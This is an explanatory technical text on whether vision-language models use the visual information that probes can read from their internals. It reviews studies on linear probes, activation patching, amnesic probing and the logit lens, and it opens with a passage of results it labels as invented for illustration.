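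All the models would score the same four captions, from "a photo of one dog" to "a photo of four dogs", in several wordings fixed in advance. The contrastive model would score them by similarity, the captioning model by likelihood, and the hybrid by both. To correct the scores, the researcher would subtract each caption's average score over the same set of noise images, for both similarity and likelihood. Another version would also add an offset to the scores for each count, fitted on the labeled pictures used to train the probe. This would give caption scoring some of the benefit the probe gets from labels, without teaching the model anything new about images.

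Invented results show how to read such a study:

| Model | Linear probe | Similarity, corrected | Likelihood, raw | Likelihood, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 92% | 55% | – | – |
| Hybrid | 92% | 70% | 66% | 84% |
| Captioning | 90% | – | 62% | 82% |

The hybrid's two corrected gaps, 22 and 8 points, were measured with the same encoder and probe, so the difference between them must arise after the encoder. If the decoder had been scored by raw likelihood, it would have looked worse than the similarity scores. The contrastive and hybrid models have equal probe scores, but their similarity scores differ by 15 points. If both models were trained on the same data, this would suggest that the captioning loss improved the agreement between images and text but did not make the count more linearly accessible.

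With 2,000 test pictures, the standard error of an accuracy of 70% is about 1 point, so the choice of pictures would not explain differences of this size. Random variation in training still could, and the researcher would need at least two runs of each model to find out. Pairing the captions with unrelated pictures should lower every score to about 25%. If it doesn't, something other than the picture is revealing the answer.

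To include free-text answers, the researcher could connect each of the three encoders to the same language model, with the same projection and instruction data. The encoders should stay frozen while the combined models are trained. Otherwise the researcher has to repeat the probes, because the encoders used to produce the answers would differ from the ones originally probed.

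## What happens to visual information on the way to a generated answer

Each stage of an encoder-decoder model such as LLaVA can discard information about a picture or make that information easier or harder to extract. The decoder can also add general knowledge, such as the fact that bananas are usually yellow.

### Naming objects in photos

Early models of this type often failed to name objects that their own image encoders could recognise. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) tested ten models on four collections of photos. Their results for LLaVA-1.5 7B are the easiest to interpret, because its encoder comes from CLIP, which can also classify a photo by matching it with text.

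| Collection | CLIP, matching | Probe on CLIP | LLaVA, free text | LLaVA, corrected likelihood | Probe on LLaVA's last layer | LLaVA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.8% | 85.2% | 22.8% | 47.6% | 77.1% | 85.7% |
| Flowers | 76.0% | 98.6% | 5.9% | 26.8% | 96.2% | 97.6% |
| Cars | 77.5% | 91.5% | 0.0% | 48.8% | 82.8% | 90.4% |
| Everyday objects (Caltech101) | 95.8% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 85.6% | 97.3% | 97.5% |

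A free-text answer counted as right if it contained the class name. CLIP had the advantage of choosing from a list of class names, but giving LLaVA a list raised its score only to 10.2% on flowers and left it at zero on cars. Scoring each class name by its probability helped much more, after correcting for names that are likely even without the picture. The names in the car collection include the make, model and year, so LLaVA could recognise a car fairly well and still almost never write its full name.

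Even with the better scoring, LLaVA was about 27 points behind CLIP on ImageNet, but most of the information missing from its answers was still inside the model. The probe in the table used the average of the decoder's output vectors. A probe on the last vector alone, from which LLaVA computes the first word of its answer, did almost as well, at 76.9%. The class was therefore still linearly accessible when LLaVA began generating its answer.

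Zhang and colleagues next trained LLaVA to write the class names, using labelled photos from each collection and changing only the projection. Its answers became about as accurate as a probe on CLIP (last column of the table). This comparison is fairer than the original one because both the probe and the model had labelled examples. The language model's weights had not changed, so it could already produce the names when given projection output in a suitable form.

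The original training data seems to explain why the projection had not learned this. LLaVA correctly classified 82.7% of photos from ImageNet classes that appeared more than 10,000 times in its training data, and 3.0% of photos from classes that appeared fewer than ten times. Across classes, the rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.76. CLIP's accuracy showed no such correlation, which suggests that the rare classes were not simply harder to recognise. LLaVA's correlation disappeared after fine-tuning. Training on captions that mentioned the class name raised accuracy to 92.0% on flowers and 85.4% on cars, so the extra data did not have to be in the form of a classification task.

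Chandhok and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their models' trouble with dog breeds, and these results make it more credible. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds.

Zhang and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions that require recognising an object and knowing something about it, such as where a guinea pig comes from. LLaVA originally scored 38.0%. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet class names alone lowered the score to 30.6%, while fine-tuning it on a mix of ImageNet and its original instruction data raised the score to 49.8%. The original model scored 55.9% when told what the object was, so better recognition after the mixed training produced about two thirds of the possible gain.

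### Tasks that require a comparison

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) chose six tasks that depend more on the picture than on knowledge. One is judging which of two objects is closer, where more names in the training data would not obviously help. The researchers paired each of four image encoders with the language model Vicuna and compared the full model's answers with a direct readout, which computes an answer from the encoder's vectors without using Vicuna.

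In three of the tasks, the model is given a marked point in one picture and must choose the corresponding point from four in another. The match may be the same spot in a scene under different lighting (low-level matching), the same part of another object (semantic correspondence) or a part with the same function (affordance). The readout picks the point whose patch vector has the highest cosine similarity to the reference. It uses a similar comparison to find the picture that shows a different object from the others. For art style, it compares which visual features tend to occur together in each painting.

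These five readouts need no training, so they lack the advantage a probe usually gets from labelled examples. For depth, however, Fu and colleagues trained a small network on four layers of the encoder, which makes that readout considerably more flexible than a linear probe.

| Task | Guessing | CLIP, readout | CLIP, full model | CLIP, blank picture | DINOv2, readout | DINOv2, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
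| Semantic correspondence | 25% | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% | 53.6% | 22.5% |
| Low-level matching | 25% | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% | 81.9% | 17.0% |
| Affordance | 25% | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% | 41.1% | 15.5% |
| Closer object | 50% | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% | 88.7% | 65.3% |
| Art style | 50% | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% | 67.5% | 53.0% |
| Different object | 32.5% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% | 59.8% | 31.5% |

The "blank picture" column shows how little the picture contributed. The CLIP-based model chose the closer object 62.3% of the time with the real picture and 61.8% with a blank one. It probably got above 50% by using the question, which names both objects. DINOv2 had the best readout on five of the six tasks, but the model built on it was not the best on any, so judging encoders by the full model's answers would hide DINOv2's strengths.

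The readouts had an easier task than the full models on correspondence, because Fu and colleagues gave them the coordinates of the marked points. The full models had to find the circles and letters in an image that combined both pictures, so some of the gap could come from failing to locate the points. The readouts also didn't perform well on every task, and SigLIP's was at chance on affordance (24.8%).

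Combining the pictures into one image does not seem to be the main problem. On the different-object task, Fu and colleagues also tested three models that accept several separate images. LLaVA-NEXT and Phi-3 scored close to chance, and Qwen-VL reached 43.0%, well below the readouts from CLIP and DINOv2.

### Which part of the model is responsible?

Fu and colleagues tested three explanations. The first was that the projection or the decoder destroys the information. For four of the tasks, they applied the readouts to the image vectors after the projection and at every decoder layer. Accuracy mostly held up until the last layer, where it sometimes fell sharply. They suggest that the last layer mainly serves to produce the next word.

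The second explanation was that the prompts were bad. To test this, the researchers added one, five or ten trainable vectors to the prompt and fitted them on 1,000 examples of each task, leaving the model unchanged. Performance improved only slightly.

Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the projection and the language model separately on 5,000 examples per task, with 16.7 million trainable parameters each time. Training the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks. It also reduced the model's preference for particular answer letters. Before fine-tuning, 49% of the answers in low-level matching would have had to change for each letter to appear as often as it was correct. This figure was 50% after training the encoder, 36% after training the projection and 12% after training the language model.

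Fu and colleagues conclude that the language model is the bottleneck. Zhang and colleagues found that training the projection was enough, but their task makes different demands. The projection in these models processes each patch vector separately. It can turn CLIP's representation of a guinea pig into something that leads Vicuna to write "guinea pig", but it cannot compare a patch in one picture with a patch in another. After the encoder, patches can exchange information only in the language model, so the comparison has to happen there. Fu and colleagues found that training the language model increased its attention to the marked points, especially in layers 4 to 6.

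The part of a model where fine-tuning helps most is not necessarily where the original fault was. These models might also be expected to have a weak decoder. According to Fu and colleagues, only the projection had been trained on images, so the decoder, Vicuna, had never been trained to compare image patches. But InternVL, Phi-3-V and Qwen-VL, whose parts were trained together, also did worse than readouts from their encoders.

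Two papers from 2026 suggest that the problem persists. In *Anchored, Not Graded*, a linear probe after the first layer of Qwen2.5-VL 3B's image encoder explained 99.2% of the variation in the slant of a textured surface, but the model's own judgements of slant were poor. *VLMs Need Words* argues that models neglect visual details in favour of things that have names, and compares how well they match points on named and unnamed objects. Such a bias would fit both the success of training on class names and the failures on point matching.

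### From layer to layer in the decoder

Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, measured the rise and fall of visual information in the decoder more closely by examining the vectors that its attention uses. In each layer, attention lets a token collect information from earlier tokens but not later ones. Every token has a key, which affects how much attention it gets, and a value, which is the information it passes on. Because the models in the study place the picture before the question, the picture's values are the same whatever the question is.

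The table shows results for LLaVA-OneVision 7B, whose developers fine-tuned its SigLIP encoder along with the rest of the model. Most tests compare vectors directly, but the first uses a linear classifier trained on five examples. Higher scores are better, and the units differ between rows.

| Task | Fine-tuned encoder, after projection | Best values in the decoder | Original SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
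| Separating an object from its background | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| Outlining the object that several photos share | 58.4 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| Outlining objects of a named class | 51.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 |
| Outlining a described object | 59.6 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Matching points between photos | 36.9 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
| Following an object through a video | 57.4 | 65.8 | 59.8 |

The decoder's best values scored higher than its input on every task. Since the decoder gets no further information about the picture, it must have made existing information easier to use. Scores for outlining objects rose gradually to a peak at layers 14 and 15, then fell steeply. Scores for matching points rose mainly in layers 7 to 10. The size of the improvement is uncertain because Liu and colleagues report the best result from all layers and attention heads, and the best of many scores tends to look good partly by luck.

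This is less reassuring than the nearly level curves that Fu and colleagues found, but the two studies used different models, tasks and vectors, so they do not directly contradict each other. A fall in the later layers may also be harmless, because by then the tokens that produce the answer may already contain the necessary information from the image.

Text placed before an image can change the image's vectors, because attention can then carry information from the text to the image. On night-time photos of highways, telling the model the time of day and the type of road before showing the photo raised the outlining score from 63.4 to 68.2. The score was 63.2 with an irrelevant sentence and 62.1 with a wrong description. On ordinary photos, the score improved by at most 0.7 points.

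Liu and colleagues also checked how often the model answered wrongly although its values gave the right answer. This happened in 33.3% of questions about art style and 7.5% of questions about matching points. The first figure is close to what unrelated answers would produce. On art style, the values were right for 81.1% of questions and the model for 53.8%, so if the two had nothing to do with each other, the values would be right and the model wrong in

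$$0.811 \times (1-0.538) \approx 37\%$$

of cases. The same calculation for matching points gives 26%, far above the actual 7.5%. The model's answers therefore hardly followed the values on art style but followed them fairly closely on matching points. Some of that agreement could simply come from questions that are easy for any method.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) reports that in the deeper layers of several model families, attention often goes to the relevant part of the image even when the answer is wrong. Some wrong answers therefore have a cause other than failing to find the relevant region.

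### What later training does to the encoder

The original SigLIP beat the fine-tuned encoder on all six of Liu and colleagues' tasks. They interpret this as a loss of visual information during fine-tuning, and on three tasks the decoder's best values were still below the original SigLIP's. But they measured the fine-tuned encoder after the projection and the original SigLIP without one. The projection could have caused some of the decline, or the information could have changed form.

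Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, compared encoders before and after this kind of training, without the projection in between. They collected photos of 708 kinds of object with a typical colour, converted them to greyscale and evened out the brightness. They then trained linear probes to predict the typical colour, for example yellow for a banana. They tested each probe on kinds of object that were not in its training data, so it could not succeed by memorising that bananas are yellow.

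Always answering "white", the most common colour, would be right for 14% of objects. Probes on the encoder DINOv2 were right for between 41.8% and 48.0%, and accuracy rose with the size of the encoder. DINOv2 learned from images without text, so an encoder does not need captions to group objects in a way that reflects their colours. To check that the greyscale pictures did not reveal the colour, Chen and colleagues used photos of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. When these photos were converted to greyscale, a probe could predict the usual colour but not the altered one.

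Three of the models examined had fine-tuned encoders. In Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, both built on CLIP, an object's typical colour was harder to decode from the fine-tuned encoder than from the original CLIP. The decline was considerably larger when the probe had to identify the object itself. In PaliGemma, built on SigLIP, the encoder's scores hardly changed, so fine-tuning does not always make an encoder's output harder for a linear probe to decode.

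Much of the information that seemed lost in the CLIP-based models became decodable again at later stages. In Molmo, colour was almost as decodable in the first decoder layer as in the original CLIP, and object identity recovered in later layers. In mPLUG-Owl, object identity recovered mostly at the projection, before the language model. Any image-specific information decoded at these later stages must have been present in the encoder's output, so training had changed the form of the information more than it had removed it.

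The evidence from object identity is stronger than the evidence from colour. A language model with enough information to identify a banana could answer "yellow" from its knowledge of typical colours, even if the encoder no longer represented colour. Identity has to come from the picture, and the probe's accuracy fell to about chance when the picture was blank.

A probe on a fine-tuned encoder can therefore underestimate how much visual information the rest of the model receives. If Chen and colleagues had probed only Molmo's encoder, they might have concluded that training had destroyed its ability to recognise objects.

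The models' answers varied much more in accuracy than the probes did. When asked for an object's typical colour, Molmo was right for 44.5% of objects, mPLUG-Owl for 25.6% and PaliGemma for 4.1%. The best probes on their decoders' image vectors scored 42.7%, 40.6% and 43.2% respectively. PaliGemma did much worse than it would have by always answering "white", which suggests a problem with the question or the form of the answer. Google designed PaliGemma as a base for further fine-tuning, so it may not have handled an unfamiliar question well.

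### How the decoder compensates for a weakened encoder

A decoder can also do some of the encoder's work when the encoder's output is poorer than usual. In the study of object parts mentioned earlier, *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues weakened the encoder in several LLaVA-style models and tested them on 567 photos with outlines of parts such as ears and tails. A patch showing part of a leg can be hard to identify alone, so the task requires information from the surrounding patches.

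They did not train a probe. They applied the model's own output layer to the vectors at each image patch, a method called the logit lens, which gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary. If the correct word has rank $r$ among $V$ words, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\log r}{\log V}$$

and each part gets the score of its best patch. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a score of 0.8 means that the correct word ranks about eighth. The intact models scored about 0.8 or more on average.

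The researchers then blocked attention between the patches of a part and the rest of the picture. Blocking it only in the decoder made little difference, so the encoder had normally combined information from different patches already. Blocking it in both caused a large drop. When they blocked it only in the encoder, the decoder recovered most of the loss over its layers by combining the information itself.

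How much the decoder could recover depended on which encoder layers were disrupted. In LLaVA 13B, blocking attention in the last six of CLIP's 24 layers had almost no lasting effect, but blocking the last 18 was nearly as harmful as blocking all 24. The early layers apparently extract basic visual features that the decoder cannot reconstruct. Blocking more layers also made the correct words appear later in the decoder. The 7B models recovered less, and a model with a 1.1-billion-parameter decoder showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

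These results fit the earlier probes of Gemma 4 12B, whose early layers seem to do an encoder's job. They don't show that a decoder can make up for every weakness in an encoder, because the blocked patches still contained information about their own part of the picture and the other patches contained the context. If an encoder had discarded all information about the number of objects, no decoder could recover it. The logit lens also shows which words score highest for the patch vectors, not how the model would answer a question.

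### The linear separability ceiling

If a decoder can improve on the vectors it receives, a probe on the encoder does not set a strict upper limit on the accuracy of the answers, but it can still serve as a reference. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav, 2025) proposed such a reference for Bongard problems, which are visual puzzles with six pictures that follow a rule, such as "a person is performing a jump on a motorcycle", and six that do not. The model has to decide whether a thirteenth picture follows the rule.

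To compute the linear separability ceiling, Vompa and colleagues average the encoder's output vectors for each picture and scale the result to length 1. They then average the six positive pictures into one vector, $c_P$, and the six negative ones into another, $c_N$. The new picture, with vector $v$, counts as positive if it is more similar to $c_P$:

$$\cos(v,c_P) > \cos(v,c_N) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad v\cdot\left(\frac{c_P}{\lVert c_P\rVert}-\frac{c_N}{\lVert c_N\rVert}\right) > 0$$

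The right-hand side is a linear classifier without an offset, computed separately for each puzzle from twelve labelled pictures. Its accuracy over all the puzzles is the "ceiling". The model is given the same twelve labelled pictures as the classifier.

A decoder can exceed this score because it is not restricted to a linear rule or to averages. In the earlier example of a cube and a sphere, the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) meant a red cube, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) meant a blue one. If the rule of a puzzle were "the cube is red", both averages would be (0, 0), so the linear rule could not tell red cubes from blue ones. A decoder that checked whether the two numbers were equal would always be right. Another linear classifier could also exceed this score in some puzzles, since the difference between two averages is not always the best direction.

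Vompa and colleagues gave eight models the same puzzles with eight prompts that varied the order of the pictures and whether the model reasoned before answering. The table gives the results on the Bongard OpenWorld test, where guessing is right half the time and people scored 91.0%.

| Model | Linear separability ceiling | Answers, worst prompt | Answers, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 84.0% | 52.4% | 80.6% |
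| Gemma 3 4B | 89.8% | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| Pixtral 12B | 76.0% | 62.4% | 84.2% |
| InternVL3 14B | 70.2% | 55.8% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 87.8% | 51.2% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.6% | 54.6% | 93.2% |
| InternVL3 78B | 75.6% | 64.4% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 86.8% | 89.2% | 93.6% |

Six of the eight models beat the ceiling with their best prompt, although the paper describes a pervasive failure to do so. Choosing the best of eight prompts after seeing the results favours the models somewhat. Qwen2.5-VL 7B rose from near chance to 92.2%, mainly because the new picture came last instead of first. On a harder test, about people interacting with objects, only Qwen2.5-VL 72B was clearly above the ceiling.

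Vompa and colleagues identify two ways a model's answers can be more accurate than a linear rule applied to the encoder's output. Pixtral's decoder made the pictures easier to separate, and the same linear rule scored 88.0% on its last layer, compared with 76.0% on the encoder's output. In Qwen2.5-VL 72B, the linear rule scored lower on the last layer (74.8%) than on the encoder's output, yet 93.6% of the model's answers were correct. They conclude that this model uses a non-linear decision process. This is plausible, but they applied the rule to the vectors at the picture positions, while the model computes its answer at the end of the prompt. The answer could be linearly accessible there even if it isn't at the picture positions.

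Stronger evidence comes from adding trainable vectors after the pictures in Phi-3.5's prompt. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so these vectors cannot change how the model represents the pictures. They still raised its accuracy from 59.0% to 94.2%, ten points above the ceiling, so the model must already have had the information and most of the necessary processing. This result also weakens the case against prompts in *Hidden in plain sight*, where at most ten trainable vectors had little effect. On the harder test, the same method raised Phi-3.5's accuracy only from 52.1% to 63.2%, below the ceiling of 71.9%, while fine-tuning the model's weights raised it to 78.6%.

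Training only the projection raised Phi-3.5's accuracy on OpenWorld to 90.2%, but the gain depended on the prompt. With the pictures arranged differently, accuracy was 73.8%, below the untrained model's 79.4%. Fine-tuning only the language model gave 92.4% with the first arrangement and 89.6% with the second. A projection that works well with one prompt may therefore not have solved the general problem, so there is reason for some caution about Zhang and colleagues' success with training the projection.

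The ceiling is less informative when a question requires knowledge or reading. For ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with pictures, Vompa and colleagues calculated a ceiling of 46.2% using CLIP's image and text encoders, but Phi-3.5 answered 87.4% of the questions correctly. Much of that difference probably comes from the language model's knowledge and the text of the questions, so it is weak evidence of how well the model uses its image vectors.

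Better linear separability does not guarantee better answers. Vompa and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on the harder puzzles with an added loss that pulled each new picture's vector towards the average of its group. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the added loss raised the linear rule's accuracy on the last layer from 63.6% to 82.0%, but raised the accuracy of the model's answers only from 78.6% to 79.2%. On A-OKVQA, a set of general questions about photos, the model's score fell from 74.3% before fine-tuning to 64.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 55.7% after fine-tuning with the added loss.

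## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

When a probe recovers the right count from a model that answers wrongly, it is tempting to conclude that the model knew the count and failed to express it. That conclusion rests on a chain of claims:

1. A probe recovers the count from the model's internal vectors.
2. So the vectors contain the count.
3. So the model could use the count.
4. So the wrong answer is a failure of expression.

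A probe's high accuracy on new images, with suitable controls, is good evidence that the vectors contain the count. The claim that the model could use the count is ambiguous. It may mean only that some set of weights could extract the count, which is equally true of the pixels. The important question is whether the model's own later layers respond to the part of the vectors that the probe reads. Using the word "expression" further implies that the model arrived at the right answer and then lost it.

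Recording a model's internal vectors cannot show whether the model uses what a probe reads from them. Suppose a vector contains two numbers, both 1 for three-legged animals and −1 for two-legged ones, and the model computes its answer from the first number only. A probe on the second number is always right, and so is the model, so the second number seems to matter. To find out that it doesn't, a researcher has to change it while keeping the first number fixed, and see that the answer stays the same. If only the second number is correct for an unusual picture, the probe will be right and the model wrong. No later layer uses the second number, so this error would not mean that the model had worked out the right answer and failed to express it.

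### Replacing an internal state

State replacement, also called activation patching, is one way to intervene. The researcher runs the model on two pictures with the same question, for example an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs, and stores the state for each, which is the vector at one layer and one position in the sequence. The researcher then runs the model on the ordinary picture again, replacing its state with the one from the edited picture. If the answer moves towards "three", the later layers respond to something that differs between the two states. If a probe can tell the states apart but replacement changes nothing, the information is decodable at that position but the model does not use it from there.

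However, the model may use the same information from other positions. Replacement can also succeed trivially at the last layer, where the model computes its next word from a single state. Replacing that state with the one from the edited picture must reproduce the edited picture's answer.

Researchers also block attention between positions to see what the model can no longer do. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that this measures the damage from losing a path, not whether the model normally uses that path, so the paper adds state replacement.

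### Removing the direction a probe reads

Amnesic probing removes a property from the vectors and checks whether the model gets worse at its main task. If a probe reads the direction $w$, scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces each vector $z$ with

$$z' = z-(w\cdot z)\,w$$

Then $w\cdot z'=0$ for every input, so the probe gives the same output each time. Other directions may carry the same property, so in *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a new linear probe after each removal and removed its directions too. They stopped when a new probe's accuracy was no more than a point above that of always guessing the most common label.

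They applied this to BERT, a language model, and measured how often it predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, original | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
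| Type of name | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Phrase starts are the clearest case of information that a probe can decode but the model does not use. The probe's accuracy was well above the 59% expected from guessing, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only 0.085. However, when the words BERT had to predict were masked, removing phrase-start information lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions.

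The table also shows a weakness of the method, which removed so many directions that removing random ones was almost as harmful as removing grammatical relations. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They needed 779 projections to remove grammatical relations, although BERT's vectors have only 768 numbers, and random removal did more damage than targeted removal. They had better results with mean projection. For each label, it removes the direction from the average vector of all other labels to the average vector of that label. With 41 directions removed, word prediction fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for random directions.

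For four equally common object counts, mean projection would remove only three independent directions, so it should do little damage to unrelated information. But if covered area is correlated with the count in the pictures, mean projection would remove information about area too. It would also leave any non-linear trace of the count, which a language decoder might still use. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found that methods which change a property to another value were more complete and reliable than methods which remove it. Every method it tested traded off changing the property fully against leaving everything else intact.

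### Edited pictures and familiar counts

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, combined probes with state replacement. They used 197 image pairs from VLMBias, a collection of images showing familiar things with unfamiliar counts. In each pair, an edit changes the correct answer while the question stays the same. The questions cover subjects such as animals' legs, chess pieces, and parts of flags and logos.

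Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138, it gave the same answer after the edit. Rewording the question as a command ("Count the legs of this animal") made little difference.

Zhou and colleagues trained a probe for every decoder layer to predict the count from the state at the end of the prompt. They took the training photos from another collection and kept only those in which the model had counted correctly. The probes were small networks with two hidden layers, so their success doesn't show that a linear probe could read the count.

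They then looked at the edited pictures for which the model gave the familiar count. In 49.8% of these failures for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model, the probe gave the true count a probability above one half at some intermediate layer where it was over 90% accurate on held-out photos. Searching many layers for one success raises these percentages, and the true count may be close to the familiar one, as with three legs instead of two. It would be useful to compare how often a wrong count on the other side of the familiar one, such as one leg, passes the same test.

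### From internal change to answer

To see whether these internal differences mattered, Zhou and colleagues defined a margin, which is the score for the edited count minus the score for the familiar one. For each pair, let $u$ be the change in the probe's margin at a given layer when the edited picture replaces the normal one, and $M$ the change in the model's own margin. They fitted

$$M = a+\beta\,\hat{u}+\varepsilon$$

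where $\hat{u}$ is $u$ in units of its standard deviation, $a$ is a constant for each topic and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The slope $\beta$ was 0.12 for layers 12 to 23 and 0.88 for layers 24 to 35. The 7B model and a LLaVA model showed the same late rise, starting at different relative depths.

The weak relationship in the middle layers is more informative than the strong one near the end. At the last layer, the probe reads the state the model uses to compute its answer. Zhou and colleagues also trained the probes only on photos the model answered correctly, where its answer matches the true count. The late probes may therefore have learned to read the answer the model was about to give, which would make a strong relationship almost inevitable.

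State replacement provides causal evidence, but only for the 3B model. Zhou and colleagues ran the model on the normal picture, replaced its end-of-prompt state with the one from the edited picture, and measured how far the margin moved towards the edited count. Replacement had almost no effect in the early and middle layers. The average shift was 0.067 after layer 26, 0.223 after layer 27 and 0.301 after the last layer. Nearly all of the increase at layer 27 came from that layer's attention step, which collects information from other positions.

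Replacement at the last layer reproduces the edited picture's scores, so the shift of 0.301 must be the whole average difference between the model's responses to the two pictures. Layer 27 therefore accounts for about half of this difference, and 74% of it is present after that layer. But the whole difference is small, multiplying the odds of the edited count relative to the familiar one by only about $e^{0.301}\approx 1.35$, and the model gives the edited count for only 6 of the 197 edited pictures. The experiment explains how a weak response to the edit reaches the answer better than it explains why the response is weak.

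Another experiment suggests that training could strengthen the response. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the language model on VLMBias pairs, which raised accuracy on the analysed pictures from 11.6% to 65.2%. When they put only the fine-tuned middle layers into the original model, accuracy was 24.3%. The training pictures came from the same collection, so some of the improvement could come from memorisation.

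Correct answers don't prove that a model used the relevant detail either. Zhou and colleagues blurred the pictures in twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until object outlines had disappeared. Depending on the model, 29% to 48% of answers never changed, averaged over the benchmarks. On RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but 93.3% of the unchanged answers were correct. This is partly to be expected, because an unchanged answer is as correct as it was for the clear picture. A model that answers "no" whenever it can't detect an object would keep all its correct "no" answers.

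### One position or all of them

Zhou and colleagues replaced only the state at the end of the prompt. The image positions still held the normal picture, and attention in layer 27 could bring its count back in. The model could therefore still be using image information in the middle layers, even though replacing states there had little effect.

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, measured how much the choice of positions matters. They used pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and replaced the model's states with those from a picture of the same object in its usual colour. In nine models, replacing the state at the end of the prompt changed between 0% and 1% of answers to the usual colour. Replacing the states at all positions changed between 60% and 84%.

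The higher figures are close to guaranteed, because after such a replacement the remaining layers receive no information from the blue banana. Comparing image and text positions is more useful. Replacing only the image positions changed 51% to 84% of answers, while replacing only the text positions changed at most 2%. So at the layers tested, the colour information that decides the answer was still mostly at the image positions.

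When the models wrongly gave the usual colour, linear probes for the real colour were about as confident as when the models were right. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models detect the real colour but prior knowledge overrides it. Their replacements show that image information determines the answer when a model correctly says "blue", but they don't show what happens to that information when the model wrongly says "yellow". The real colour might have no influence, or it might raise the score of "blue" by too little to change the answer. One can distinguish these possibilities by measuring the margin, as Zhou and colleagues did, but not by counting changed answers.

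A third study shows that a decodable answer can be misleading. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) applied the logit lens to the middle layers of three models as they answered yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present. The right word had ranked first at some middle layer in 74.5% of LLaVA-1.5's errors, 91.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's and 68.5% of InternVL3's. Yet replacing single states in these layers changed none of 50 answers for LLaVA-1.5, none of 44 for Qwen2.5-VL and one of 50 for InternVL3.

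Zhang takes this to mean that the models encode the right answer without using it. But when a model wrongly said "no", the middle layers favoured the right answer, "yes", in 95% to 100% of cases, and when it wrongly said "yes", they favoured "no" in fewer than 5%. This suggests a simpler explanation. In these errors, the middle layers seem to have favoured "yes" whether or not the object was there, so the right answer may often have appeared by accident.

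### Latents trained to resemble the image

Some models generate a few extra vectors, called latents, before they answer, as a kind of visual scratch pad. The language model produces these latents, and training pushes them to resemble the image encoder's vectors for the relevant part of the picture. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) trained five variants of Qwen2.5-VL-3B to test whether the latents help. They fitted linear probes to predict the correct answer letter from the latent that the model feeds back into itself, and from the state where the model computes its answer.

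| Variant | Similarity to target | Task accuracy | Probe at answer state | Probe at latent | Change with latents set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.555 | 70.2% | 69.1% | 32.5% | −2.6 |
| Noise added in training | 0.556 | 71.7% | 66.0% | 41.9% | −2.6 |
| Matching loss dropped midway | 0.464 | 69.6% | 64.9% | 33.0% | −1.1 |
| Two stages | 0.777 | 57.1% | 50.2% | 35.6% | 0.0 |
| Three stages | 0.769 | 57.1% | 48.7% | 34.6% | +2.1 |

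Task accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with probe accuracy at the answer state and 0.20 with probe accuracy at the latent. The variants whose latents most resembled their targets did worst on the task.

The correlation of 0.98 is calculated from only five variants, which form two groups, three with accuracy near 70% and two at 57.1%. Most of the correlation comes from the difference between these groups. Among the three better variants alone, it is about 0.01. Zhang and colleagues give an interval of 0.69 to 0.99, which accounts for chance in the test questions but not for the small number of variants. Some correlation is also expected because the model computes its answer from the state that the probe reads.

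On this test of 191 questions, always choosing the most common letter would be right 37% of the time, and only one variant's probe score at the latent was higher. But a latent could contain a useful detail, such as a colour, without indicating which letter stands for it.

The interventions are therefore better evidence of whether the models use the latents. When Zhang and colleagues set the latents to zero, added noise to them or replaced them with latents from another question, accuracy never changed by more than about 4 points, or eight questions. The models hardly relied on the latents, no matter how closely the latents resembled the image.

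### Attention and location

*Seeing but Not Believing*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, also tests whether the attention in a model's deeper layers can improve its answers. The method uses that attention to darken the less relevant parts of the picture, and the model then gets the question again with the darkened picture. On four sets of questions, mostly about text in documents and photos, this raised the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 5.67 percentage points across eight models. Just telling the models to look at the evidence changed the score by less than a point.

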